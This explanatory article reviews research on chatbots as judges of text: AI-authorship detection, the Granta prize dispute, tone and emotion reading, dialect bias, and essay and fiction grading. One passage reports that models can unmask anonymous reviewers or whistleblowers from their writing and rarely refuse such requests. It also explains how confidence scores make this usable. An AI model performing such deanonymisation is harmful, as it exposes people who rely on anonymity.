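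Carbon therefore disagreed with Pangram about 41 of the 188 articles. If people had written all 41, Pangram's false-positive rate on this news would be almost 5%, far higher than in any recent test. More likely, Carbon missed most of them, which suggests that it detects a smaller share of AI articles in current news than the 97% it detected in the public datasets. Some of the 41 may also mix human and AI writing, and the two tools could reasonably differ on those. The test can't show how many AI articles both tools missed, because it counts those as agreement.

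One author, Bradley Emi, is a founder of Pangram, and the company gave the project free credits. These ties give little reason to doubt the main finding, that a cheap chatbot can match Pangram, because that result is unlikely to help the company. They matter more for the news test, because Pangram could not lose it.

#### Dates in the text

A model can also rely on clues unrelated to style. In about a tenth of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as proof that it predates LLMs. That is a poor argument if someone has since run the text through a chatbot. On AI prose with human ideas, Opus was right 80% of the time overall but only 35% of the time when it used this argument.

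The dates may not have caused the drop, because old drafts that an AI has lightly edited contain old dates and are hard to classify anyway. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 190 texts that mentioned a year and changed every year to 2026. The three strongest models they tried changed at most four verdicts each on prose and on ideas, no more than when they judged the same text twice. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on ideas, almost all from human to AI, and its accuracy on them fell from 85% to 70%.

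The explanations that chatbots give for their verdicts may also be unreliable. When two leading models judged the same text, they reached the same verdict about 97% of the time but often differed on which evidence had decided it. A teacher who repeats a chatbot's reasons to a student may be presenting an argument that had little to do with the verdict.

#### Which model, and which question

Most users don't run a research prompt on the best available model, and the choice of model makes a large difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released in July 2026, misjudged 18% of the human texts. When it flags a text as AI-generated, the odds that AI wrote it rise about fivefold, compared with more than 900-fold for GPT-6.1 Sol on the clean English texts.

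The prompt matters less than one might expect for prose, and a lot for ideas. Desai and colleagues tried four versions on GPT-6.1 Sol, using about 5,500 texts:

| Prompt | Prose: accuracy | Prose: false positives | Ideas: accuracy | Ideas: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 88.3% | 3.4% | 85.0% | 22.9% |
| With definitions | 88.8% | 3.8% | 92.0% | 11.3% |
| With structured reasoning | 88.5% | 3.2% | 96.6% | 3.4% |
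| Prose and ideas together | 89.8% | 3.3% | 97.0% | 2.2% |

When a strong model is asked whether an AI wrote a text, a simple question works almost as well as an elaborate prompt. A question about whether the ideas came from an AI should first define what that means, because without a definition the model attributed more than a fifth of human ideas to an AI. The false-positive rates for prose are much higher here than Sol's 0.1% on the clean English texts, so this sample must have been harder. It is useful for comparing prompts, but not for predicting how often Sol will be wrong.

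#### OpenAI's advice

OpenAI still tells users, on its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* (updated in October 2026), that ChatGPT cannot reliably judge whether an AI wrote a text or whether ChatGPT itself wrote it.

The first part is out of date for OpenAI's best models. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, was right about the prose of 99% of the human texts and 99% of the fully AI-generated ones. The advice is still sensible in general, because many users don't know which model is answering them. On the sample of 860 texts, the small GPT-6 Luna was right about the prose 80% of the time and Sol 92%.

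A model that can distinguish AI-written text from human writing may still be unable to tell whether it wrote the text itself. In a separate test, Desai and colleagues asked Sol to name the exact model behind AI-written texts, and its answers were correct about 0.1% of the time.

### When *Granta* asked Claude

In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad. Readers on social media thought the story's style looked AI-generated. Boing Boing's *Granta published a likely AI-written story as a prize finalist* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies the use of AI, ran the story through the AI detector Pangram, which rated it 100% AI.

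*Granta* looked into the accusation, although it had not chosen the winner. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said in a statement that the magazine had shown Claude the story and asked whether it was AI-generated. According to Claude's answer, the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but a few passages had the kind of odd, specific detail that models rarely produce, and any human core was probably in those passages.

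Futurism's *It's a Lit Mag World* reported that the statement baffled the literary world. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) quoted a calypso singer's phrase for such arrangements, "himself to himself". Rausing had been more careful than the mockery implied. She noted that the chatbot's critique might reflect its own bias, and *Granta* kept the stories online until the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, reached a conclusion.

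The Foundation examined the regional winners' drafts, timestamped files, notes and outlines. It concluded that none of the winners had used AI to create their stories, and on 1 July it named Nazir the overall winner (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize.

Desai and colleagues write that *Granta* "was not naive, but just a few months early", which is fair as a comment on the method. Rausing did not name the version of Claude, but Opus 4.7, the newest one in their test that was available at the time, was right about the prose of 84% of the sample. Fable 5.2 scored 92% six months later.

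A better model might not have helped, though. Pangram was already among the most accurate tools for this task, and if the Foundation is right, Pangram and Claude were both wrong about the same story. Their agreement may not have been independent confirmation, since both tools, like the readers who first raised the alarm, may have been responding to the same style. The drafts and notes were separate evidence that neither tool had access to.

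Claude's verdict was also vaguer than it sounded, because "not produced unaided" covers both a story that a chatbot invented from nothing and one in which it tidied some sentences. *Granta* needed to know which of these it was accusing the writer of. Asking separately about the ideas and the prose would at least have distinguished the two.

The dispute also raised the question of bias. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that several literary prizes faced similar allegations that year, and that all the accused authors were nonwhite. It also reports that the Caine Prize winner, whose case was still open in October, has since been cleared.

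Pangram does not seem to flag Commonwealth fiction routinely. Kejera (2026) reports in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that when Pangram processed all the prize's winning stories since 2012, it found signs of AI in those by Nazir and two other writers. Five regional winners a year would make about 75 stories. But a tool that treats all writers alike can still harm some kinds of writer more than others if people mostly use it to check their work.

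### Naming the AI

Desai and colleagues also asked five models which AI had written a text. They had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and op-eds from the same prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and Fable 5.2 did so for nearly all. For texts by the other eight companies' models, Fable 5.2 did best, at 35%.

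When Fable named Anthropic, it was right 51% of the time, and when it named OpenAI, 39%, because it also credited these two with many texts from smaller companies. The 98% is therefore not the chance that an answer of "Claude" is right. Smaller companies supplied 21 of the 34 models in the test, so Fable's answers should be right more often where most AI text comes from the big three.

Fable, Opus and Argon mistakenly attributed nearly all the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training its models on Claude's output, and a model trained that way could pick up Claude's style. Chatbots can rarely identify the exact version of a model. Of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, Fable named the right version for only one.

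### Naming the person

The strongest models can sometimes identify a human author from one text, without a list of candidates. The best evidence comes from a study of 15,136 peer reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study, had been a programme chair of the conference and had ethics approval to use the reviews. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%.

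A chatbot can identify an author only if it has already learned how that person writes. Desai and colleagues had the models rate the familiarity of each name from 0 to 3 without showing them any text. Fable identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of new comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by users with none. A teacher can't use a chatbot to check whether a particular student wrote an essay, because the chatbot has almost certainly not learned how that student writes.

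Chatbots can identify writers by more than their style. Among 1,559 published reviews from other fields, Fable named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't. Topic alone was rarely enough. Given five keywords about each of 34 new papers, Opus named one of the authors for 12% of them. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text.

The models' stated confidence helps predict whether they have named the right author, which makes their ability to identify authors more dangerous. On the public texts, Fable was right 87% of the time when it put its confidence at 25% or higher. Someone trying to unmask an anonymous reviewer or a whistleblower can ignore the low-confidence answers and act on the rest.

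People at risk of being identified have few defences. When Desai and colleagues had an AI rewrite peer reviews to disguise the author, Opus's success rate fell from about 41% to 15%. But of 34 stories by authors it knew very well, it still recognised about 28 after rewriting, down from 32. The models refused fewer than 2% of the requests the researchers sent through the companies' programming interfaces. Deleting old posts does not help against existing models, which have already learned from them.

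## Asking a chatbot how a text sounds

When someone asks a chatbot whether an email sounds rude, the answer is a prediction of how a reader would take the words. The text often has too little information to predict this well. "Nice of you to join us" is a jab at a colleague who arrives ten minutes late, but a welcome to one who is back from sick leave. A chatbot that receives only the sentence has to guess which is meant. Cultures also differ in how much directness they accept, and a remark that is harmless between old friends may offend a stranger.

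Researchers test the validity of such predictions by checking whether a model agrees with people as well as people agree with one another.

### How far people agree

Human agreement on emotion is low. For GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit comments, three to five people labelled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions or "neutral". *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all of them chose the same label for only 13.6% of the comments, and that no two people had a label in common for 6.3%. For sarcasm, which is usually a yes-or-no question, *Yor-Sarc* (2026) lists English studies in which human raters reached a kappa of 0.56 to 0.67, and reports 0.77 for its own Yoruba texts.

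Models agree with one another more than people do, which can make their readings look better founded than they are. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three people and three models gave yes-or-no verdicts on the emotion in passages of text. The models were unanimous on 85.2% of the passages and the people on 62.6%, but the majority verdicts of the two groups matched on only 58.1%. Any two of the people agreed on about 75%. (When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the figure is 62.6% plus a third of the remaining 37.4%.)

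When all three models agreed, their answer matched the human majority 65.8% of the time, so the same reading from three chatbots is weak evidence that people would share it. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that models agree with one another mainly on neutral and positive emotions, but people often ask about tone because they suspect it is negative.

### Plain cues and hints

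Models recognise bluntness much better than they recognise hints. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the model GPT Luna 5.6 to classify remarks from Werewolf, a party game with hidden enemies, as blunt, friendly, deferential or indirect. Its labels matched those of two researchers on 91% of 43 remarks, with a kappa of 0.88. These were clear cases, because Li and colleagues left out nine other remarks on which the two researchers disagreed.

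The judge did worse on 135 pieces of feedback from *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025). In each, a speaker privately rates something like a recital or a presentation from 0 to 3, then comments on it. Agreement with the human labels fell to 70%, and kappa to 0.59. The judge recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only one of the 14 indirect criticisms.

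Li and colleagues explain the gap using the example "It was interesting". The people who labelled the feedback knew that the speaker's private score was 0 out of 3, so they recognised the remark as a criticism. The model had only the words, which could equally have come from someone who enjoyed the performance. The result shows that words alone can be too little to judge from. It doesn't show that the model is worse than people at taking hints, since a fair comparison would give both the same information. Speakers often choose ambiguous words deliberately because, as Zhao and Hawkins explain, they are trying to be accurate without hurting the listener.

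The judge was also less consistent about remarks it didn't label blunt. Li and colleagues ran it three times on 1,429 remarks from other games. It labelled 178 of them something other than blunt, and its three labels for 81 of those did not all match.

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models reason as experts do, found a similar pattern. Models rated the politeness of messages and explained their ratings. GPT-5-mini then compared each point in the explanations with a list of politeness cues that psychologists had approved, and the psychologists reviewed a sample of its decisions. They found GPT-5-mini reliable on overt cues such as "please" and "thank you", but it gave too much credit to hedges such as "I think" and "could you". It also accepted "we" as a sign of solidarity in a message where the word referred to an institution. On emotion, it handled emojis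 and open praise well but had trouble with irony and mixed feelings. The review covered only 10 to 20 examples per task, so it is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes the model makes than of how often it makes them.

Havaldar and colleagues also tested whether models with more expert-like explanations were more accurate. They found no consistent relationship across six models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a chatbot can explain its verdict as a psychologist would and still be wrong.

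### Judging empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of chatbots. The study used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another responds. Three communication experts, a group of crowd workers (people paid for small online tasks) and three models rated the responses on 21 points. The table gives agreement as a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. The model shown is Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the figure for agreement among the experts is the median of the three pairs.

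| Did the response… | Experts with one another | Experts and model | Experts and crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| show understanding by paraphrasing? | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 points | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The model did as well as an expert on most points by the usual test of validity. The test slightly favors the model, because its ratings were compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's. The crowd workers had the same advantage and still did far worse. The model's prompt also included example ratings, which someone who simply asks "was this reply kind?" does not provide.

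Dismissed emotions were the clear exception. Questions and advice are visible in the text, but a dismissive reply can look like sympathy. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has, while one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings.

For one of the four collections of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. Kumar and colleagues could compare ratings on six points, and the crowd workers agreed with the recipients more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The researchers warn that the crowd workers and the recipients may both have rated generously. Even so, a model that matches experts may be a poor guide to how the recipient felt, which is what someone who asks about tone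 usually wants to know.

### Emotion and sarcasm across languages

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test in several languages. The researchers had GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, label social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. For each emotion, they calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of posts expressing that emotion that it finds. They then averaged the four scores, so a perfect result is 1. The last column gives the result for a classifier they trained on posts from the same collection.

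| Posts | GPT-6 Luna | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| German, Reddit | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| German, Facebook | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| English, tweets (SemEval-2018) | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| English, Reddit (GoEmotions) | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Spanish, tweets (SemEval-2018) | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| French, Facebook | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Italian, tweets | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Luna averaged 0.71 over all ten collections, and changing the wording of the prompt moved that average by only about 0.01. Its scores depended more on the collection than on the language, and both its best and worst results were in German. The Facebook collections contain only one or two fearful posts per language, so a single mistake can lower the score a lot. On GoEmotions, the trained classifier did far better than Luna, which suggests that some of Luna's errors came from not following that collection's labelling habits rather than from misreading the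 posts. The task was easier than real life, though, because the researchers had removed posts that expressed more than one of the four emotions.

Language mattered more in *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), which covers emotional reactions that differ between cultures. GPT-4o scored 0.76 in English but 0.58 in Chinese and 0.59 in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 in English and 0.36 in Swahili. The scoring is lenient because it accepts either of the two most common human answers. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the gaps may have narrowed.

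Small models may also label more comments as disapproving than people do. Inoshita and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on comments from GoEmotions. Three of the four chose "disapproval" more often than people did, by 16 to 27 percentage points, and "neutral" correspondingly less often. All four did best on emotions with telltale words, such as gratitude, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval. Each model labelled every comment 40 times, and how much its answers varied was only weakly related to how much people disagreed (a correlation of 0.20 to 0.24). People may therefore disagree about a comment even when a chatbot gives the same reading every time.

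Sarcasm often depends on the voice. *MuSaG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025) compared how well nine models and people detected sarcasm in statements from German television. People relied heavily on the sound, while the models did best on text. A meeting transcript pasted into a chatbot therefore leaves out much of what the people present used to tell whether a remark was serious. With an email, a human reader lacks the sound too.

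### The writer's dialect

Agreement with human raters is a poor test of a chatbot's verdict when the raters share a prejudice, and people have long judged speakers by their dialect. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. They paired tweets in African American English with standard American English versions with the same meaning, and measured which adjectives the models associated with each writer. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports that most models linked the African American English versions to traits more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt explicitly mentioned African Americans, the descriptions were much more favourable. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that this contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained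 with human feedback.

Later tests have found the bias again. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate 2,019 such pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the African American versions as less polite, less articulate and less intelligent. Most of the differences were small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, but they generally grew when the two versions appeared side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 50% larger. The crowd workers who wrote the standard versions may have toned the tweets down, which could explain some of the politeness gap but would not easily explain the lower scores for intelligence.

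Abdullah and Orji extended the method to Nigerian English, using ten open-weight models and adjectives people might use for a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more probable, and Nigerian Pidgin made them 13% more probable. Standard Nigerian English made them about 15% less probable, so the models did not penalise every Nigerian variety. The effects are only somewhat larger than those of a trivial change, such as whether the speaker likes red or blue. Some of the Pidgin effect may be due to confusion, since "loud" and "quiet" both became more probable. The study measured word probabilities, not the verdicts a chatbot would give a user.

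Simple English does not seem to carry a similar penalty. When Li and colleagues rewrote a Werewolf player's messages with a narrower vocabulary but correct grammar, other AI players trusted that player about as much as before.

These experiments used open or older models, so they can't show how large the bias is in the strongest chatbots of late 2026. They do show why a user should ask separately how a reader would judge a message and whether that judgment is fair. For example, a chatbot may correctly predict that a prejudiced landlord would find a message rude, but that doesn't mean the writer was rude.

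### Getting a more useful answer

The most obvious remedy is to tell the chatbot who wrote the text, to whom, what happened before and how the two usually talk. With "It was interesting", the missing fact was the speaker's real opinion, which no rewording of the question could have supplied. It is better to give facts, such as "She normally signs off with a joke, and this time she didn't", than interpretations, such as "she's being cold with me again", because an interpretation reveals which answer the user expects, and models tend to lean towards that answer.

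A user can also ask how specific readers might take the message, such as a manager of ten years, a new client and a colleague still learning English. For a draft, these predictions can be useful even if they aren't accurate. If one of the readers could plausibly take "I expected this sooner" as a reprimand, the writer can easily reword it. If someone else sent the message, the chatbot can list possible readings but has little basis for choosing between them, and asking the sender may be the only way to find out what they meant. When comparing the tone of two people's messages, asking about each in a separate chat is safer, given what happened when Kondapally and colleagues put tweets side by side.

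It also helps to ask the chatbot which words its verdict is based on. If it points to an insult, an order or a missing thank-you, the user can check the text, and these are the cues models and people agree on most. If it calls a two-line reply "passive-aggressive" only because the reply is short, it is guessing at the sender's intention, and the sender may just have been busy.

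## Asking a chatbot how good a text is

Researchers test a chatbot's verdicts on quality, like its verdicts on tone, by comparing them with human ratings, often from teachers, editors and other experienced readers.

### How far experts agree

For *Art or Artifice?* (2023), ten writing lecturers, literary agents and trained writers assessed 48 short stories, 12 from *The New Yorker* and 36 by chatbots of the time. Three experts read each story and answered 14 yes-or-no questions about its craft. Their agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.41. It ranged from 0.27 for two questions, including whether the parts of the story formed a satisfying whole, to 0.66 for two others, including whether the story had a meaning below the surface.

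The experts agreed more closely on how many of the 14 tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. The choice of stories probably raised that figure, because the *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests on average and the chatbots' stories passed between 9% and 30%. Experts would find it harder to agree about 48 stories of similar quality.

Agreement is lower still in scientific peer review. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Kappa averaged 0.17 across the 26 results that used it. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* attributes such low figures partly to kappa itself. Measured with a different version of kappa, agreement between reviewers at a German journal was substantial on which papers to accept, though not on which to reject.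 But Bornmann and colleagues' other measure, the intraclass correlation, also averaged only 0.34, which means that differences between manuscripts accounted for about a third of the variation in reviewers' scores.

Averaging several reviewers' scores makes a rating more reliable. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) cite studies of grant applications in which the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer was between 0.17 and 0.37, so a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly consider good. In their own data, 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders, stable habits of individual reviewers explained only about 3% of the disagreement, so correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would remove very little of it.

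Experts can do much better than this. In *RAVEL* (2026), pairs of writing experts scored AI-written texts with a kappa of 0.71.

### What it means to match an expert

A chatbot can match experts and still be a weak guide to quality if the experts barely agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) had an AI system run small research projects and write reports on them. They recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise to choose the better report in each of ten pairs, with five people per pair. Two experts made the same choice 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That is a kappa of about 0.16, nearly the same as in journal peer review.

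GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time and with the majority on eight of the ten pairs. The experts were so divided that even a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with at most 78% of their individual choices.

The sample is too small to show that GPT-5.5 was better than a second expert, since the 95% interval for its agreement runs from 54% to 80%. The reports were also all written by AI, so the result may not hold for papers written by people. And if the experts split three to two on a pair, five different experts might well have preferred the other report. An author who asks GPT-5.5 which of two reports is better probably learns little, about as much as from asking one more reviewer.

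A chatbot that agrees with human raters on one task may disagree with them on another. When ten human raters scored the research ideas behind the reports, those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came last of four sources. In a separate tournament, GPT-5.5 ranked Gemini's ideas second, very close to first. The tournament included more ideas and put more weight on originality, which could explain the difference.

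### Fiction

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared people's ratings of 200 very short stories with those of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. People had posted 100 of the stories on a Reddit forum, and five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 20 each. The 115 human raters gave 441 ratings, about two per story, scoring 11 qualities from 1 to 5. Neither the human raters nor Llama was told who had written each story.

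Tutone and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of story pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.31 means the raters order about 66% of the pairs the same way, and 0.01 means 50.5%. The table gives tau for three of the 11 qualities, for the human-written stories only.

| Quality | People's average, human / AI stories | Llama's average, human / AI stories | Tau |
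|---|---|---|---|
| Elaboration (richness of detail) | 3.17 / 3.54 | 4.86 / 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 3.16 / 3.27 | 4.90 / 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Surprise | 3.20 / 3.07 | 4.77 / 4.90 | 0.01 |

Llama's ratings agreed most closely with people's on elaboration, which had the highest tau of the 11 qualities, and barely correlated with people's on surprise. People's and Llama's creativity scores also seemed to reflect different things. People's correlated with novelty, originality and surprise, while Llama's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise.

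Llama 3.3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, so the study can't show how well those would do. An average of two ratings is also an unreliable standard, which lowers the correlation for any judge, but that doesn't explain why Llama gave nearly every story close to full marks.

Newer models have also had mixed results as judges. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. On the human-written half, the models' average rank correlation with five human raters was 0.40 for originality, 0.34 for creativity, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Simple statistics, such as vocabulary variety, correlated with people's ratings of originality and elaboration about as well as the best model did.

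Disagreement among readers explains only part of this weakness. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1,200 concepts that people use to describe texts. One model labelled texts according to a concept, and another tried to infer the concept from the labels. The researchers then projected how the results would change with stronger models. Models could already communicate local features this way, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Results for features of a whole text, such as the coherence of a fictional world, looked likely to improve. Results for "comic voice" and other concepts that depend on identity and social groups looked unlikely to improve. People agreed moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that models handled poorly, so readers often share a judgement that the models can't reproduce.

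### Student essays

Models do better on student essays, where the criteria are usually explicit. For *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) had two English tutors mark 96 short argumentative essays using a rubric, a table that describes each level of performance on each criterion. Both tutors marked 24 of the essays, and only one marked each of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked all 96 with the same rubric.

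| Criterion | Agreement between the tutors | Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Organisation | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Vocabulary | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Language use | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Total mark | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The first column gives Krippendorff's alpha and the second a weighted kappa, so small differences between the columns mean little. But the gap on content is large, nearly twice the gap on language use. Without the rubric, GPT-4.1's agreement on the total fell to 0.76.

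The 0.88 is probably higher than ordinary marking would give. All 96 texts were revisions of the same four essays, and students had made some of the revisions using feedback from GPT-4.1. On 640 different essays by second-language students, GPT-4.1's agreement with expert marks was 0.68.

In a much larger test, Sunkavalli (2026, *LLM Judges as Raters*) had 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 essays in English. Each model's marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks. If marks follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means a model and a human marker put two randomly chosen essays in the same order about two-thirds of the time.

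The models differed far more in how harshly they marked. On the Brazilian exam, which is marked from 0 to 1,000, the harshest model's average mark was 219 points below the most lenient model's. On the English essays, the gap was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. The models were also less accurate than a second trained rater on three of the four sets of English essays.

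These correlations are lower than some earlier results. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) cites research in which models agreed with human raters on overall marks almost as closely as the raters agreed with each other. The human marks may explain part of the difference, since the Brazilian ones came from practice websites that publish no details about their markers.

#### Writers in a second language

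Models can mark an essay down for its phrasing even when told not to. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 180 constructed answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing. The researchers added grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing, then told two models to mark the answers without penalising style. Every kind of change lowered the essay marks, by between 0.64 and 4.25 standard deviations, but marks in mathematics and programming hardly moved.

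Evidence from real essays is harder to interpret. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's open model Gemma 3, trained to mark essays, on 12,100 TOEFL essays. The model put 78% of them in the same band (low, medium or high) as the human markers did. Within each band, it gave higher marks to essays by speakers of European languages than to those by speakers of East Asian languages.

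Some of that gap may be deserved. The medium band covers marks from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5, and the public data don't show where in the band an essay fell. Human markers put 61% of German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of Japanese speakers'. So the German speakers' medium-band essays were probably closer to the top of the band, and a fair marker would have given them somewhat higher marks too.

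Human readers have similar biases. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) found that Japanese raters scored emails by learners lower than matching emails by native speakers, not only on fluency but also on the writer's perceived status and on solidarity with the writer. Six LLM judges showed the same pattern in a weaker form. They also treated learners differently depending on their first language, which the human raters did not. A model that agreed perfectly with these raters would have shared their bias.

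### Ranking and marking

A judge can put texts in the right order and still give them the wrong marks. Suppose people and a model mark four texts out of 5:

| Text | People | Model | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| B | 3 | 4.2 | +1.2 |
| C | 4 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| D | 5 | 4.8 | −0.2 |

The order is the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1. But the model's average is 4.4 instead of 3.5, and its marks span 0.8 points instead of 3. With a pass mark of 3.5, people would fail A and B, and the model would pass everyone.

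Subtracting the difference in averages doesn't solve the problem, because A would still get 3.1 and D only 3.9. The marks also need stretching:

corrected mark = 2 + 3.75 × (model's mark − 4)

This gives 2, 2.75, 3.9 and 5, all close to the human marks. But the correction also magnifies random variation, so if the model's mark for an essay changes by 0.1 between attempts, the corrected mark changes by almost 0.4. If a judge gives every text the same mark, as Llama did for the creativity of the AI-written stories, no correction can rank the texts.

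Correcting a chatbot's marks properly requires essays that people have already marked. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 of them were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can fix. In the worst case, the correction cut the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10%. The correction needs rechecking whenever the model changes, because moving to a newer version shifted the average mark by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that didn't notice the new version could mistake the shift for a change in its students' writing.

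#### Drafts, comments and grades

A writer choosing between two drafts needs to know only which is better, so a lenient or harsh judge does no harm as long as it treats both drafts alike. But the two-thirds figure for student essays is probably too high for this purpose, because it applies to randomly chosen essays, and two drafts of the same essay are usually much closer in quality. If the chatbot only slightly prefers one draft, the writer has little reason to follow it.

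Comments can be useful even when the mark is wrong, because the writer can check each one against the text. Bai and colleagues had students revise essays with different kinds of feedback from GPT-4.1. One group got a score and a general comment. Another could ask why the essay got a certain level on a criterion, why it didn't get a higher one, and how to reach it. This detailed feedback raised scores by about 27 points out of 100, compared with 16 for the general comment. Students who received it also improved more when they later revised without AI.

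GPT-4.1 measured these gains itself, so they may partly reflect its own preferences. One student complained that the system kept producing longer text without adding content.

Grading is the most demanding use of a chatbot's judgment because the marks themselves have to be accurate for every group of students. The evidence doesn't support leaving grades to an uncalibrated chatbot. A calibrated one could serve as a second marker, with a teacher rereading any essay where the two marks are far apart.

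### A cheap and consistent reader

One argument for using models is that they cost less than experts. An expert reading of one story cost $20 in *Art or Artifice?*, while GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts on authorship cost about three cents each in the test by Desai and colleagues. Models can also be very consistent. When GPT-4.1 marked the same essay five times, its total typically varied by less than two points out of 100. And if a single model marks every essay, no student gets a harsher marker than the others.

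However, a consistent model repeats most of its errors each time it runs. Fifteen runs therefore don't add the reliability of fifteen reviewers, whose errors partly cancel out. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated runs made marks more stable but not more accurate. If the model undervalues non-native phrasing, it will do so for every second-language writer it marks.

Whether a model is "no worse than one human reader" depends on the reader. GPT-5.5 seems to meet that standard for research reports, where experts barely agree with each other. The models in Sunkavalli's study mostly fell short of it when compared with trained essay raters, and Llama fell far short on surprise in fiction. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Those models have become much better at recognising AI writing and may also be better at judging quality, but that would need a separate test.

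The most serious objection is that models reward surface polish. GPT-4.1 agreed with the tutors more closely on language use than on content, Llama judged creativity mostly by richness of detail, and texts with non-native phrasing got lower marks even when the substance was the same. A model with this bias can still agree well with teachers, because students who write polished sentences often have better arguments too.

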